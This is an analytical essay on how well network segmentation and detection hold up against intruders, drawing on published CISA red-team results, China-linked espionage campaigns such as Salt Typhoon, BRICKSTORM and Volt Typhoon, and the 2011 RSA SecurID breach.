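The chances of passing several boundaries multiply only when an intruder has to pass them one after another. With two separate ways in, the intruder needs only one to work. Suppose that over two months an intruder has a 10% chance of crossing from the enclave and a 60% chance of getting in by phishing. If these are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%, and a perfect enclave boundary would lower it only to 60%. If phishing had a 5% chance of success, the same improvement would cut the total from 14.5% to 5%. The boundary's value therefore depends mostly on how hard the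 Windows network is to enter from outside, which nobody can tell by inspecting the boundary.

The boundary held, but a better argument for the first view is that it forced the team to try phishing, which was riskier. Sending email to strangers leaves a record and depends on someone making a mistake. The agency's security software detected and quarantined the initial phishing payload, but staff did not always review such alerts each day. The phishing gave the defenders a chance to detect and stop the intrusion, which they missed.

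The test can't show how a well-segmented network would have fared, because the agency didn't have one. Nearly all its internal servers could reach each other, and the sensitive ones had no special restrictions. The red team got past partly built segmentation and poor password control. Someone who thinks segmentation only slows intruders can fairly reply that real organisations often look like this one, with some firewalls off and some old accounts forgotten. In a newsletter from SANS, a security training organisation, outside experts said that most red-team exercises succeed, usually through missing patches or weak credentials. One asked why an attacker would use a secret flaw when a known one is good enough.

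For the same reason, the crossing times from this test are a poor guide to other networks. The team took 20 days to get from the first workstation to the domain, a third of the 60 days per boundary assumed in the model of delay, but this was one team in a network where passwords were easy to find. A real intelligence service might have moved faster with better tools, or more slowly because being caught would have had consequences.

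### What the defenders saw

Several people at the agency noticed parts of the intrusion, according to CISA's detailed findings. CISA also says its red team "remained undetected by network defenders throughout the first phase", and the headline of ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* said nobody noticed for five months.

The forensics team's incident report on the original break-in to the Solaris enclave covered only the vulnerable servers and did not adequately account for how the red team had spread and kept its access. The Solaris administrators spent weeks investigating odd behaviour on the network, but the security operations centre didn't know about their work, and it wasn't in the forensics report. The red team could see the administrators searching for its files, so it reinstalled its access in a different place and under a different address. In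 the model of delay, detection and eviction are one event, but here the defenders found a foothold and acted on it without evicting the red team.

The agency's most conspicuous miss was 8 GB of continuous traffic that a bug in one of the team's tools produced in a single afternoon. The agency's tools did not classify it as anomalous. Spread over five hours, 8 GB is about 3.6 megabits per second, roughly the rate of one streamed film, so it would hardly show in a large agency's total traffic. Someone looking at a single machine's traffic could notice it, but only if they knew what that machine normally sent. CISA recommends recording such baselines. It also found that most of the agency's machines, including domain controllers, could connect out to large blocks of addresses at a commercial cloud provider, which gave the team many possible destinations for its traffic. Nobody was monitoring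 the agency's name-lookup traffic, because the defenders believed that their parent organisation was doing it.

When the defenders identified one of the team's tools, they wrote detection rules for it. The rules caught several similar copies but missed the other six kinds of control software the team was using. CISA says the defenders were used to internal red teams with familiar methods, so a new team with different methods got past nearly everything. The team could also read some of the detection rules on machines it had taken over, and it put its files in locations those rules excluded.

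The agency sensibly kept most of its threat hunting and incident response in a separate domain with one-way trust, but a shared server and staff habits weakened that separation. The red team had already compromised the identity-management server, which served both domains, and identified it as a likely route into the defenders' domain. Staff also discussed active investigations using accounts in the compromised domain.

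These detection failures are stronger evidence than the crossing times, because the test gave the defenders some advantages that a real intrusion would not. The team reported its own point of entry the day after using it, left the logs in place and eventually tried to be noticed. When the team notified the operations centre in June, the centre still did not appear to be investigating it. Slow detection was not inevitable, though. Starks (2026) reported in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated* that, in a later pair of CISA tests, a water facility quickly detected and blocked the team.

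In the collaboration phase, the team withheld the names of its files, machines and addresses so that the defenders had to learn to find them. Once the operations centre began responding to security alerts as part of its daily work, it identified new attempts at lateral movement. But to work out the full extent of the intrusion, the agency had to combine records from individual machines, internal traffic, outgoing traffic and logins, and it had kept some of its logs for only 60 to 90 days.

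A patch or new passwords would not have been enough to remove the team's access, because the team held private login keys that would have kept working after every password in the Solaris enclave had changed. The agency eventually removed those keys, changed the passwords, deleted more than 30% of its Windows service accounts as unnecessary, and rebuilt whole clusters of servers from scratch.

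## Other CISA red-team tests and the difference detection made

The federal agency had both slow detection and weak boundaries, so its test can't show what quicker defenders would have changed. A later pair of CISA tests comes closer to showing this. The red team attacked two organisations at the same time with similar methods, and CISA published the results on 25 August 2026 in an advisory called *A Tale of Two SOCs* (security operations centres). Organisation A provides government services and Organisation B is a water and wastewater utility. CISA named neither, and Starks reports that both took part voluntarily.

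CISA's red team took over the entire Windows domain at both organizations and reached sensitive business systems and cloud services. Organization A noticed nothing. Organization B isolated the first compromised machines within minutes, and the test continued only because the utility's staff gave the team access again.

### Organisation A

The red team got in through a web application that still had its default passwords, which let it send email from an internal address. Phishing from that address gave it access to four workstations. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), two default settings then gave it control of the domain. The team found more credentials in unprotected files, including cloud keys that never expired. The fullest account of the advisory, by ComplianceHub (2026), mentions no network boundary that delayed the team.

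A's security software sent the SOC several low- and medium-severity alerts, but thousands of false alarms, many rated higher, obscured them. A also had more than one SOC, and each used its own security product and couldn't see the others' screens. In one case, analysts examined an alert the red team had caused, couldn't establish who owned the server or what it did, and closed the alert as a false alarm.

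The team then read the SOC's email and chat messages and recorded keystrokes and screens on the analysts' workstations to find out whether anyone suspected anything. An intruder with this access can stop when an analyst becomes suspicious and resume when the analyst goes home. A long undetected stay can therefore make later detection less likely, as well as giving the intruder more time. The model of delay omits this effect because it holds the defenders' eviction rate constant.

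### Organisation B

At the utility, three people clicked a link in a phishing email. Each click set off a medium-severity alert about a program loading an unexpected file. The SOC isolated the three workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes, and staff wiped and rebuilt them before returning them to their users.

The intruders got information that isolation couldn't take back. According to Trout's *A Water Utility Caught CISA's Red Team in Two Minutes*, before the SOC acted, the team used one workstation to copy the directory's records of users, groups and computers and how they relate to one another.

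CISA then switched to an "assume breach" test. Trusted agents at the utility ran the team's software on an internal machine under an ordinary user's account, giving the team the access it would have had if nobody had caught it. The team found a readable password for a service account in a configuration file. That account had broad rights over a domain controller, and the team used it to compromise the domain.

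The next boundary separated the team from the utility's operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps. The team found a saved connection file on an office workstation, and the file's name pointed to the OT network. The workstation could reach a bastion host, a server that is the only way from one network into another. The host accepted a password taken from a file-transfer service without requiring a second proof of identity. CISA wrote that the team now "had visibility over the OT network".

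The team ran its software on the host, but the host blocked outgoing internet connections, so the software couldn't report back. Running it also set off an alert, and the SOC quarantined the host.

In *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), WaterISAC, the water industry's security information centre, credits B with blocking an attempt to reach its control network. That is a little generous, because the team had already passed the only login on the route. Trout lists five controls that worked at B and says only one, the second proof of identity on user accounts, prevented anything. But Trout sells gateways that check identity at this kind of boundary, and its count understates the value of the outbound block, which denied the team the remote control it wanted without anyone having to read an alert. The block acted on the team's software, however, so an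 intruder who only looked around through the login and installed nothing might have triggered neither the block nor the alert.

### Past the network and into the cloud

At both organisations the team also crossed from the internal network into cloud services, and network boundaries had little effect on whether it succeeded. B synchronised its internal directory with Microsoft's cloud identity service, so control of the directory gave the team a way to sign in to the cloud. When the team first tried this with the account that performs the synchronisation, an automatic alert fired and staff blocked the account. The team then used its control of the directory to sign in as other people. It could not get into any account that required a second proof of identity, and the accounts without that requirement seemed to be mostly ones used by software.

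The team still found an application with permission to read and send mail for every employee. The application belonged to a disabled account, which the team re-enabled and used to give itself access. It could then read any mailbox from the public internet. B had built alerts for this kind of unusual activity, but Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, notes that they fired after the team had established its first cloud access.

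A control that applies login conditions to applications as well as people would have blocked the same trick at A. CISA says its red team has never seen an organisation use this control.

Neither organisation had a procedure for revoking the tokens that keep a cloud session open, so the intruder could keep reading B's mail even if B rebuilt a workstation.

### What the quick response changed

The crossing model gives each defender a single average time to eviction. If B's were 20 minutes everywhere, an intruder who needs 60 days per boundary would have a 0.02% chance of crossing even one. Yet the red team took over the domain. B reacted quickly when a malicious file ran on an office workstation, and again at the bastion host, but it seems to have detected very little in between. Trout argues that monitoring would not have caught those intermediate steps because they used permissions the utility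 itself had granted. Better monitoring might catch some of them, but an organisation would still detect intruders at different speeds at different boundaries, and a patient intruder will look for the slow ones.

Paganini's headline describes both organisations as fully compromised. That is fair for A, but the red team compromised B's domain only after the utility gave the team a foothold. A real intruder would have had to gain that foothold unnoticed, and all three of the red team's attempts to do so failed.

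Catching all three attempts is a good result, but three is a small sample. A SOC that catches 80% of such attempts would catch three in a row about half the time, and one that catches only 37% would do so one time in twenty. Against the 80% SOC, an intruder who makes ten more independent attempts has an 89% chance of at least one going unnoticed. Assuming ten independent attempts is generous to the intruder, who loses some tools and warns the defenders with each failure. Still, "assume breach" was a reasonable way to continue the test, because it stands in for an attempt that a determined intelligence service would eventually get right.

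Detection at B therefore made it harder for the red team to get in and removed the team from the host beside the pumps, but it did not protect the domain or the mail.

### A segmented network whose boundaries shared a directory

CISA's 2022 test was the one on a deliberately divided network. The organisation was a large critical infrastructure operator with sites across the United States, and CISA describes its network as "segmented with both logical and geographical boundaries".

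The team used phishing to get onto two workstations at separate sites, then onto a third machine. From there it reached a misconfigured server and then the domain controller. It used forged credentials to move to machines at several sites. When every site shares a directory, compromising that directory can defeat both the logical and the geographical boundaries.

The route ended close to the organisation's most sensitive business systems. CISA (2023) reports that a multifactor authentication prompt kept the team out of one of them. The team had what CISA calls a viable plan for reaching a second, but the assessment period ended before they could carry it out.

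The defenders noticed none of this and didn't react even when the team tried to provoke a response, although CISA credits the organisation with a "mature cyber posture". Industrial Cyber's *CISA red team shares key findings to improve network monitoring and hardening* adds that most of the servers, including domain controllers, could connect to the internet without restriction. At the water utility, restricting one host's internet access had cut off the team's software, but here the team could have run similar software on almost any server it took.

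### Seen early, acted on late

The next test, which CISA published in November 2024, targeted another critical infrastructure organisation. It lasted three months, according to the summary *CISA Conducts Simulated Cyber Attack Exercise* (2024). The team researched the organisation's staff and sent phishing emails to 13 people who were likely to deal with outsiders. One replied and ran two malicious files, but the attempt failed.

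The team got in through a hidden page that an earlier security assessment had left on a web server. The page gave remote control of the server, which was in the outer zone, the buffer network where an organisation keeps its internet-facing machines. From there the team moved to the internal network, took control of the domain and reached several sensitive business systems. It also reached a human machine interface, a dashboard for operational technology (CISA, 2024).

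The outer zone is meant to contain the compromise of a public server. It didn't in this case, which CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) attributes to too few network-level protections. The organisation's defenders had found evidence of the team's early activity but didn't act on it promptly. Schwartau's formula adds detection time to reaction time, so their short detection time didn't make up for their long reaction time.

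"Detected" is therefore too coarse for comparing these tests. An alert can fire without anyone reading it, as at A, or someone can find the evidence and respond too late. ComplianceHub suggests that auditors ask separately whether an alert fired and whether a person acted on it. The last column of this table follows that advice.

| Organisation | Duration or timing | Boundary | What admitted or stopped the team | Noticed? |
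|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure operator, tested in 2022 | A fixed period, which ran out before the team reached a second sensitive system | Separate sites; logins to sensitive systems | Control of the directory admitted it to the sites. A second proof of identity stopped it at one sensitive system | No, even when the team tried to attract attention |
| Critical infrastructure operator, published in 2024 | About three months | Outer zone to internal network, then sensitive systems | A page left by earlier testers and thin network protections admitted it. The phishing failed | Early evidence found, slow response |
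| Organisation A, published in 2026 | Simultaneous with B | Office network to sensitive systems and cloud | Default passwords and settings, then stored credentials, admitted it | Alerts fired, nobody acted on them |
| Organisation B, published in 2026 | First three footholds isolated in 2, 10 and 20 minutes | Office network to operational technology and cloud | Granted access and readable passwords admitted it. An outbound block and quarantine stopped it at the bastion host | Yes at entry and at the bastion host, little in between |

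Starks, Paganini and Trout's accounts of the 2026 tests give B's response times but not how long either test lasted. Without those durations, there is no way to compare how long the boundaries at A and B delayed the team, which is the quantity needed for the crossing model.

### What "ran out of time" is worth

A red team's contract sets an end date. If the team has not crossed a boundary by then, the report records it as not crossed, whether the boundary was impassable or the team was a week from getting through.

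Statisticians call such an observation censored because it ended before the event happened. It gives a minimum for the crossing time but does not directly show how much longer the crossing would have taken. If an unmonitored boundary takes a given intruder 90 days to cross on average, at a constant rate, it would hold through a 90-day test 37% of the time and through a full year about 2% of the time. With several boundaries in a row, as in the earlier three-boundary example, a short test is even more likely to end before the intruder reaches the innermost compartment.

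The 2022 test has two results of this kind, and they deserve different weight. For the second sensitive system, the team had a plan but ran out of time. If the plan needed another month on average, an intruder who stayed for 122 days, Mandiant's median for espionage cases, would complete it 98% of the time. CISA called the plan "viable", but nobody carried it out and it could have failed, so 98% is too high. Still, no defender was closing in on the team, so only the time limit protected that system. A result like this should count as a probable crossing.

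The login prompt at the first system is better evidence for the boundary, because the team got stuck there, but it covers only one assessment period. A user can approve a prompt by mistake, and an intruder who can wait a year has many more chances for that to happen than one with a few weeks. The team at the federal agency got past logins by taking over sessions that users had already opened. After the 2022 test, CISA advised using phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, which implies that other forms don't resist phishing.

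A deadline can also make a network look better at detection than it is, because hurried testers take risks that a patient intruder would avoid, such as running software on a bastion host soon after reaching it. If B's alert depended on such haste, a slower intruder might not have triggered it.

But the testers also had some advantages over real intruders. They don't risk prison or a diplomatic incident, so they can be bolder, and at B they had inside help after the defenders caught them. CISA also publishes few of its red-team results, as Starks notes, and presumably picks those with lessons in them, so the four published tests don't show that intruders can always take over the domain, even though the testers did so each time.

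Even so, each extra week that a boundary held at B gave attentive staff another week in which they might catch the team, whereas extra time would not have helped A or the 2022 organisation. A team's running out of time is therefore stronger evidence where defenders are using that time to look for intruders.

### Detection or architecture?

The paired tests suggest that detection may have made the difference. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig says in IT Pro's *The perfect SOC* that the gap between the two "had nothing to do with tools or maturity". She credits B's knowledge of what normal activity looked like. WaterISAC gives much the same explanation and adds that B didn't have a bigger budget.

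They may be right, but two organisations are too few to show it. If detection had no effect, the better detector would still do better half the time by chance. With five such pairs, the chance of the better detector doing better in every one would be about 3%.

Comparing more pairs of organisations would reduce the effect of luck but would not remove the other differences between them. A's phishing came from a trusted internal address and B's came from outside, which may have made B's easier to suspect. B's network may also have been simpler and so produced fewer false alarms to distract its defenders. A government body with many departments will have more servers with no known owner. These differences, some of them architectural, are separate from vigilance.

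The defenders at A were also divided, with each SOC using its own product and having its own view. ComplianceHub points out that the team's path from workstation to directory to cloud ran through areas with different owners. The intruder crossed these divisions with valid credentials, but they slowed the analysts. Dividing an organisation can therefore lower its eviction rate as well as the intruder's crossing rate. Since the odds depend on the ratio of the two, a badly run division could leave the defender worse off. Letting the monitoring cross boundaries that ordinary accounts can't would address this, but it would also create another shared system worth attacking.

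To separate the two effects, CISA would need to test some organisations with strong boundaries and poor detection, and others with weak boundaries and good detection. The 2022 organisation is closest to the first kind, but its boundaries were weaker than they looked because they shared a directory. B is closest to the second. It had open paths through most of its network, and it stopped the team inside the network only at the one place where it also had a restrictive boundary. Even there, the test can't show whether architecture or detection stopped the team, because the outbound block and the quarantine acted on the same piece of software and the test didn't try either alone.

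## State intruders who took over the equipment that enforces boundaries

At the federal agency, CISA's red team changed firewall rules on a machine it had taken over, and the agency's monitoring did not detect the change. Hackers linked to China have relied on a similar method in several long espionage campaigns. They take control of the router, firewall or virtual-machine manager that should keep compartments apart, and work from there.

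### Salt Typhoon in the telecom operators

A router forwards traffic between networks, and its access lists control which addresses may connect to which. A telecom operator's routers also carry its customers' traffic, so a spy who takes one over gets past a boundary and reaches traffic worth collecting.

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group that took over boundary-enforcing equipment at operators in many countries. In NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), agencies from 13 countries traced the activity back to at least 2021 and linked it to at least three Chinese companies that serve China's army and its Ministry of State Security. The agencies don't adopt the name Salt Typhoon and say only that the activity partly overlaps with that group's. According to CISA (2025), their findings come from investigations in several countries up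 to July 2025.

The intruders added their own addresses to a captured router's access lists, so the router let them through. They recorded the login traffic that administrators sent across it, which could give them passwords for other devices. They also switched off logging or deleted the logs, and some of their activity appeared in the records under the network's internal addresses.

Cisco Talos, the threat research team at the company that made many of these devices, describes how the intruders got past access lists they had not altered. They changed the internal address of a switch they controlled and connected from it to other devices, which accepted the connection because their access lists checked only the address.

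The group also used one organisation's equipment to reach another's. It attacked devices regardless of who owned them, then moved along the private links between providers or between a provider and its customers. Talos believes that in several instances the group broke into the first operator only to reach the next. An operator with a well-segmented network could still face an intruder who arrived over a link it trusted, as the partner organisations did in CISA's 2023 test.

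Accounts differ on how the group first got in. Talos found stolen credentials in every case it investigated except one, where the group had probably exploited an old Cisco flaw, and saw no evidence for reports that the group was abusing three others. The agencies later reported "considerable success" with publicly known flaws, including two whose use Talos had not been able to confirm. Cisco, which owns Talos, has an interest in blaming passwords, but Talos and the agencies may have examined different victims. Neither account relies on a previously unknown flaw. The agencies had not observed one in use, and they call the first point of entry a critical gap in what investigators know.

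The group kept its access for more than three years in one case, and it clearly reached the most sensitive network equipment. Talos reports access to core infrastructure in several instances, and NSA and its partners say the intruders collected traffic from particular customers of internet providers. In at least one case they sent data back to China. The evidence that they took stored data is weaker. The agencies say only that the intruders "may target" subscriber records and the content of communications, and they don't confirm a theft at any named operator. An advisory about break-ins doesn't cover operators that kept the group out, so we can't tell from it how often boundaries failed.

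The advisory includes one intrusion that defenders stopped, after the intruders had taken over a device and begun recording administrators' logins, probably to move further. The agencies don't say who noticed or how quickly, so readers can't tell whether a boundary gave defenders useful time.

The campaign continued after news of the break-ins at American operators came out in late 2024. Recorded Future's *RedMike (Salt Typhoon) Exploits Vulnerable Cisco Devices of Global Telecommunications Providers* (2025) describes the same group attacking unpatched Cisco equipment at other operators that December and January. A boundary that relies on intruders' fear of discovery would have done little against this group.

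### BRICKSTORM and the layer beneath the servers

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor for appliances, which are self-contained devices used for jobs such as remote access or file storage. Most appliances can't run the security software that monitors laptops and servers, and many organisations don't inventory them or collect their logs centrally. In *Another BRICKSTORM*, Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) describe intrusions that Mandiant had investigated since March 2025 at law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology firms. They attribute the intrusions to UNC5221, a suspected Chinese group, and its close associates.

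The intruders typically started on an appliance at the edge of the network. In several cases they then moved to vCenter, the program that manages an organisation's virtual machines, using valid credentials that their malware had probably captured on the appliance. Whoever controls vCenter can copy any machine it manages. In at least two cases the intruders copied key systems such as domain controllers, identity providers and secret vaults. They read the files from the copied disks without switching the copies on, so the security software inside them never ran.

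In a log that Yoder and colleagues reproduce, the intruder requested a duplicate of a domain controller at 03:37 and had deleted it by 04:06. The intruder never connected to the original machine, so any network boundary around it was irrelevant.

These intruders reached about the most protected material an ordinary company has. At one organisation, traces on a password vault were consistent with the use of a tool that extracts every credential in it. The intruders also read selected employees' email and used legitimate logins to download source code. The evidence is forensic and fairly direct, but it covers only Mandiant's clients. The finding about copied machines comes from "at least two" of an unstated number of cases.

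The average dwell time of 393 days may also be an underestimate. In many cases the logs from the original entry had expired, and investigators who date an intrusion from its earliest surviving trace tend to date it too late.

Evicting the intruders took more than finding one infected device, because they typically worked through one backdoor and kept two or more other compromised appliances in reserve. If defenders have an independent 80% chance of finding each of three footholds, they find all three only 51% of the time. At one victim, the intruders installed a new backdoor on vCenter after the investigation had begun, with a timer that kept it silent until a date months later. An organisation that stopped watching for suspicious traffic after a few weeks would have missed it.

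### Volt Typhoon at a small utility

Volt Typhoon, another group linked to China, has broken into utilities and other infrastructure. The best-documented case is the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a small public utility in Massachusetts. SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* puts the stay at 300 days, and TechRadar's *Volt Typhoon threat group had access to American utility networks* dates it from February to November 2023.

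The accounts disagree about whether the intruders got into the utility's operational technology. TechRadar says they had access to that network for ten months. Dragos, the industrial security company that investigated, says in its case study that it identified their activity "close to" the operational systems, but the study's introduction describes a breach "within their critical systems". Dragos also says the group broke in to collect data on those systems, and SecurityWeek reports that the group took some. Dragos does not report any interference with the equipment.

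The difference may not mean much at Littleton, because before the clean-up the utility carried office and operational traffic on the same network. An intruder in the office had no clear boundary to cross to reach the operational systems. The case therefore shows what an intruder can gain in 300 days on a poorly divided network, but it is poor evidence of how long a proper division would have held.

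The record of those 300 days is also incomplete. The utility was already installing Dragos's monitoring and rushed it into service after the intrusion was discovered, so Dragos's sensors could observe only the end of the stay. A dramatic intrusion helps Dragos sell its product, so its weaker phrase, "close to", is more credible than the more alarming one. The utility later changed its network's architecture, which Dragos says removed any advantage the intruders had gained from what they learned.

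Hackers attacked Poland's power grid in December 2025. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Operation Cyber Guardian Engagement*, says they did not succeed, but she doesn't say what stopped them. They could have entered the operational network and still failed to cause a blackout, so her account doesn't make Poland a better example of a utility whose operational network stayed out of reach.

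### Singapore's separate core

The strongest counter-example comes from Singapore, where the government disclosed on 9 February 2026 that a group called UNC3886 had attacked all four of the country's major telecom operators. Mandiant considers the group China-linked, and the Chinese embassy in Singapore denied involvement.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Largest Multi-Agency Cyber Operation Mounted to Counter Threat* (2026) reports that in one instance the intruders got past an operator's perimeter firewall with a zero-day, a flaw for which no fix yet existed. In another, they used rootkits, software that conceals other software, to hide their presence. They took a small amount of technical data, mostly about the networks, which would have helped them plan their next move.

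The Straits Times' *S’pore’s four major telcos came under attack by cyber espionage group UNC3886* reports that, according to the authorities, the operators had secured their most sensitive systems, such as their 5G networks, separately, and the intruders did not compromise them. The intruders did get limited access to a few critical systems, but not enough to disrupt services. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore develops its own threat detection tool*, they also reached servers that manage the operators' internal systems, so they had compromised at least part of the control plane.

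The statement about the core comes from the government and the regulator, who have reasons to reassure the public, and the official claims about customer data rest on there being "no evidence to-date" of a theft. A lack of evidence means more when people have searched thoroughly. For example, if there was a 30% chance beforehand that intruders had reached the core, a quick check with a 20% chance of detecting them would lower that only to 26% if it found nothing. A thorough search with an 80% chance of detecting them would lower it to 8% if it found nothing. More than 100 specialists worked on this response for over eleven months, so their search was probably closer to the thorough one, although rootkits make any search less reliable.

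Both separation and detection protected the core. The operators noticed suspicious activity in March 2025 and reported it, although it fell below the mandatory reporting threshold. Neither the agency nor Teo says when the intruders first got in, so their dwell time can't be compared with BRICKSTORM's 393 days. If they had been inside for only a few weeks, they may have made few attempts to cross the boundary around the core before defenders arrived. Teo said the defenders' operation had limited the attackers "for now".

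The case gives the first view conditional support. A separate core, combined with operators who reported something odd early, kept a capable state group away from the most valuable systems for at least as long as the government has been watching. This is a good result, but it doesn't show that the core would have survived three years of quiet intrusion.

Gwenda Fong, the new head of Singapore's agency, seems to draw a similar conclusion. In The Straits Times' *Singapore shifts cyber strategy after UNC3886 attacks, deploys AI security tools*, she says defenders should assume the best-resourced attackers will eventually get in. She adds that attackers must then move through the network to find what they want, which gives defenders chances to notice them.

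### What an intruder gains with the device

Fong's argument depends on somebody being able to see the intruder's movement. If the intruder controls the device that enforces a boundary, the boundary no longer blocks them, and it no longer reliably detects them because they can decide what the device reports. An owner who reads the network diagram will still assume the boundary does both.

A captured boundary device can help an intruder cross the next boundary faster as well as hide the last crossing. Salt Typhoon used captured routers to collect logins for other devices, and BRICKSTORM's operators probably did the same on appliances. In the crossing model, if control of the first device cuts the crossing time from 60 days to 30 and raises the eviction time from 180 days to 360 for the whole run, the chance of passing three boundaries rises from 42% to 79%. The sizes of both changes are guesses,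 but either change alone would raise the chance.

A captured device can still work partly as a barrier and a sensor. It blocks everyone else, and an intruder who wants to stay hidden has good reason to keep it working normally. It may also keep accurate records if the intruder doesn't erase them, as vCenter did when it logged the copying of a domain controller minute by minute. Defenders can use such a record when they find one. But on most days an organisation uses a sensor by taking the absence of such records as a sign of safety, and it can't do that with a captured device.

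Losing one device also does not open every boundary. The damage depends on how many compartments rely on that device, or on others that accept the same administrators' logins. This is the common-cause failure from the model of delay. vCenter is close to the worst case because it sits beneath every machine it manages.

### Separate management and independent monitoring

To guard against this, the Salt Typhoon advisory recommends that administrators manage network devices over a separate network that ordinary traffic can't reach, and that some other system monitor the devices.

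The agencies want every management service on a dedicated network that accepts connections only from approved administrators' machines and jump servers. That network should have no routes to customers or other providers, and should send traffic out only to approved login and logging systems. This would have helped against BRICKSTORM, where the intruders used a valid vCenter password from an appliance they had taken over. If that appliance had had no route to vCenter's login page, the password would have been useless there. The intruders would first have had to get onto an administrator's machine, where security software usually runs.

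A separate management network would have helped less against the initial break-ins. The agencies list five flaws that the Salt Typhoon intruders exploited. Going by their descriptions, three are in features for managing or setting up Cisco devices, which such a network could have hidden from the internet. The other two are in remote-access products that staff have to reach from outside.

The agencies also accept a cheaper version of the separation, in which the same routers keep a second routing table for management traffic. This protects against someone who has taken over a laptop, but not against an intruder with full control of the router, who controls both tables. A physically separate network avoids this problem, although every router still has a port on it. On some Cisco models, a built-in software environment that the intruders used sends its traffic out through the management side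 by default. The agencies therefore also advise blocking outbound connections from management ports. Otherwise, an intruder who controls one router could use the management network to log in to the other devices an organisation most needs to protect.

Separate management limits what an intruder can do after capturing a device, but it does not restore the boundary that the device enforced. A captured router still handles ordinary traffic and can copy it.

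The case for monitoring independently of the captured device is stronger, because it has worked. Several of Mandiant's clients found BRICKSTORM by scanning their backups. In several cases, investigators found the malware in an older backup image after the intruders had deleted it from the live machine. At Littleton, passive network sensors detected the intruders moving between machines.

Some of the signals are also simple. Yoder and colleagues say an appliance's management address should contact the internet only for updates and crash reports, so almost anything else deserves investigation. NSA and its partners say that routers don't typically log in to one another during normal administration. Talos recommends watching for a drop in log entries, since intruders often stop a device from logging. It also advises storing the authoritative copy of each device's settings centrally, so defenders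 can compare it with what the device is running.

A modest improvement in detection would matter. At a constant rate, an average of 393 days to detection corresponds to about a 0.25% chance of detection per day. Raising that to 1% would shorten the average to 100 days. If eviction follows detection at once, an intruder who needs an average of 60 days per boundary would then have a 24% chance of passing three boundaries, down from 65%. The intruder would still often win, so better detection works best alongside boundaries the intruder hasn't captured.

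Monitoring is hard to keep independent, though. The agencies found intruders using the victim's own monitoring tools to see when a router's settings changed, and breaking into mail servers and administrators' machines to learn whether anyone had noticed them. A monitoring system that shares the administrators' passwords, or sends alerts to a mailbox the intruder reads, is not really independent. The Salt Typhoon intruders also made stolen data hard to pick out by sending it through busy points in the network. None of these campaigns offers a comparison between similar organisations with and without separate management and monitoring, so the size of the benefit is a matter of judgement.

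Removing the intruders can be slow even after they are detected. NSA and its partners warn that a partial response can alert them, and that a lasting eviction may require defenders to map every foothold before removing them all at once. Meanwhile the intruders are still inside and may be trying to go deeper. In Singapore the response lasted more than eleven months, and a boundary the intruders did not control had to hold for as long as they remained in the network.

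## Secrets stolen from RSA, NXP and Microsoft

A telecom operator has to protect traffic that passes through thousands of devices, while an AI developer is more like a technology company with a few secrets that a foreign state would spend years trying to get. RSA lost data behind its login tokens in 2011, and NXP lost chip designs sometime between 2017 and 2020. Microsoft lost a key that could open its customers' email, and hackers used it in 2023. Each company had put some kind of boundary around the secret.

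### The open connection at RSA

RSA sold SecurID, a key fob that displayed a six-digit code, which changed about once a minute. Employees typed in the code with a password to prove they were holding the fob. Each fob calculated its codes from a secret number called a seed, which the customer's login server also held. Anyone with the seed and some idea whose fob it belonged to could produce the codes without the fob. Tens of millions of people used the fobs, so a thief with RSA's list of seeds could weaken network boundaries at thousands of other organisations at once.

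RSA kept the seeds on a server that it meant to isolate completely. *The RSA Hack, Ten Years On* (Ladkin, 2021) summarises the journalist Andy Greenberg's reconstruction for Wired, in which the supposedly air-gapped server still had one connection. A company that stores seeds has a reason to leave such a connection open, because the seeds must reach the production line, where someone loads each one into a fob and records the fob's serial number. Such an exception looks harmless because only one process uses it.

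The intruders started far from that server. According to eWeek, they sent junior staff an email titled "2011 Recruitment Plan", with a spreadsheet that exploited a flaw that had no fix yet. Sam Curry, then a senior RSA executive, says in Malicious Life's *RSA Breach* that they had first broken into a recruiting partner with weaker security, so the email seemed to come from someone RSA knew. The intruders then gained higher privileges and moved through the network. RSA had a tool that should have stopped encrypted data from leaving, but Curry's colleague Dave Castignola says it had become corrupted and let the data out.

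On the evening of Monday 14 March 2011, an employee noticed an outgoing stream of data whose profile "didn't look right" and shut down production, Castignola and Curry say in the podcast's first episode. Malicious Life reports that the shutdown interrupted the theft. RSA was not sure until Wednesday that the intruders had taken SecurID data, and it told the public 21 hours later.

RSA may have had earlier chances to stop the theft. Curry first heard of an incident during the company's annual conference, in the week of 14 February, and believed staff had "pretty much contained" it. If that was the same intrusion, the intruders had about four more weeks in the network. Curry also says analysts left the intruders there to study them. The analysts planned to evict them on "the 15th", and then found a second group that had got in by hacking the first. He doesn't name the month, but if he meant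 March, the theft came to light the day before the planned eviction.

Defenders using Schwartau's formula try to shorten their reaction time, but RSA's analysts deliberately lengthened theirs because they thought they had the intruders "boxed in". Studying intruders before evicting them can help, but the analysts could only contain the group they knew about.

### What the theft cost RSA

The intruders took an encrypted file, and RSA didn't know whether they had also taken its key. Curry now thinks they hadn't. The intruders tried again in April and failed because RSA's systems were still shut down, and in October the company found evidence that they had come back for the key. Curry concludes that the breach was "probably a non-event".

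RSA's statements at the time suggest otherwise. ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011) quotes the chairman, Art Coviello, confirming that hackers had used the stolen information in "an attempted broader attack on Lockheed Martin", the defence contractor. Lockheed separately confirmed the link, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*. RSA had commercial reasons not to admit this, so its admission deserves more weight than what an executive recalled ten years later on a podcast made with his current employer.

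Curry also makes a small error in presenting the second group as something the public never learned about, because that October SiliconANGLE (2011) reported RSA's description of two teams. Both versions of the theft could still be true if the intruders took other useful data, such as records of which customer had which fobs, though that is a guess.

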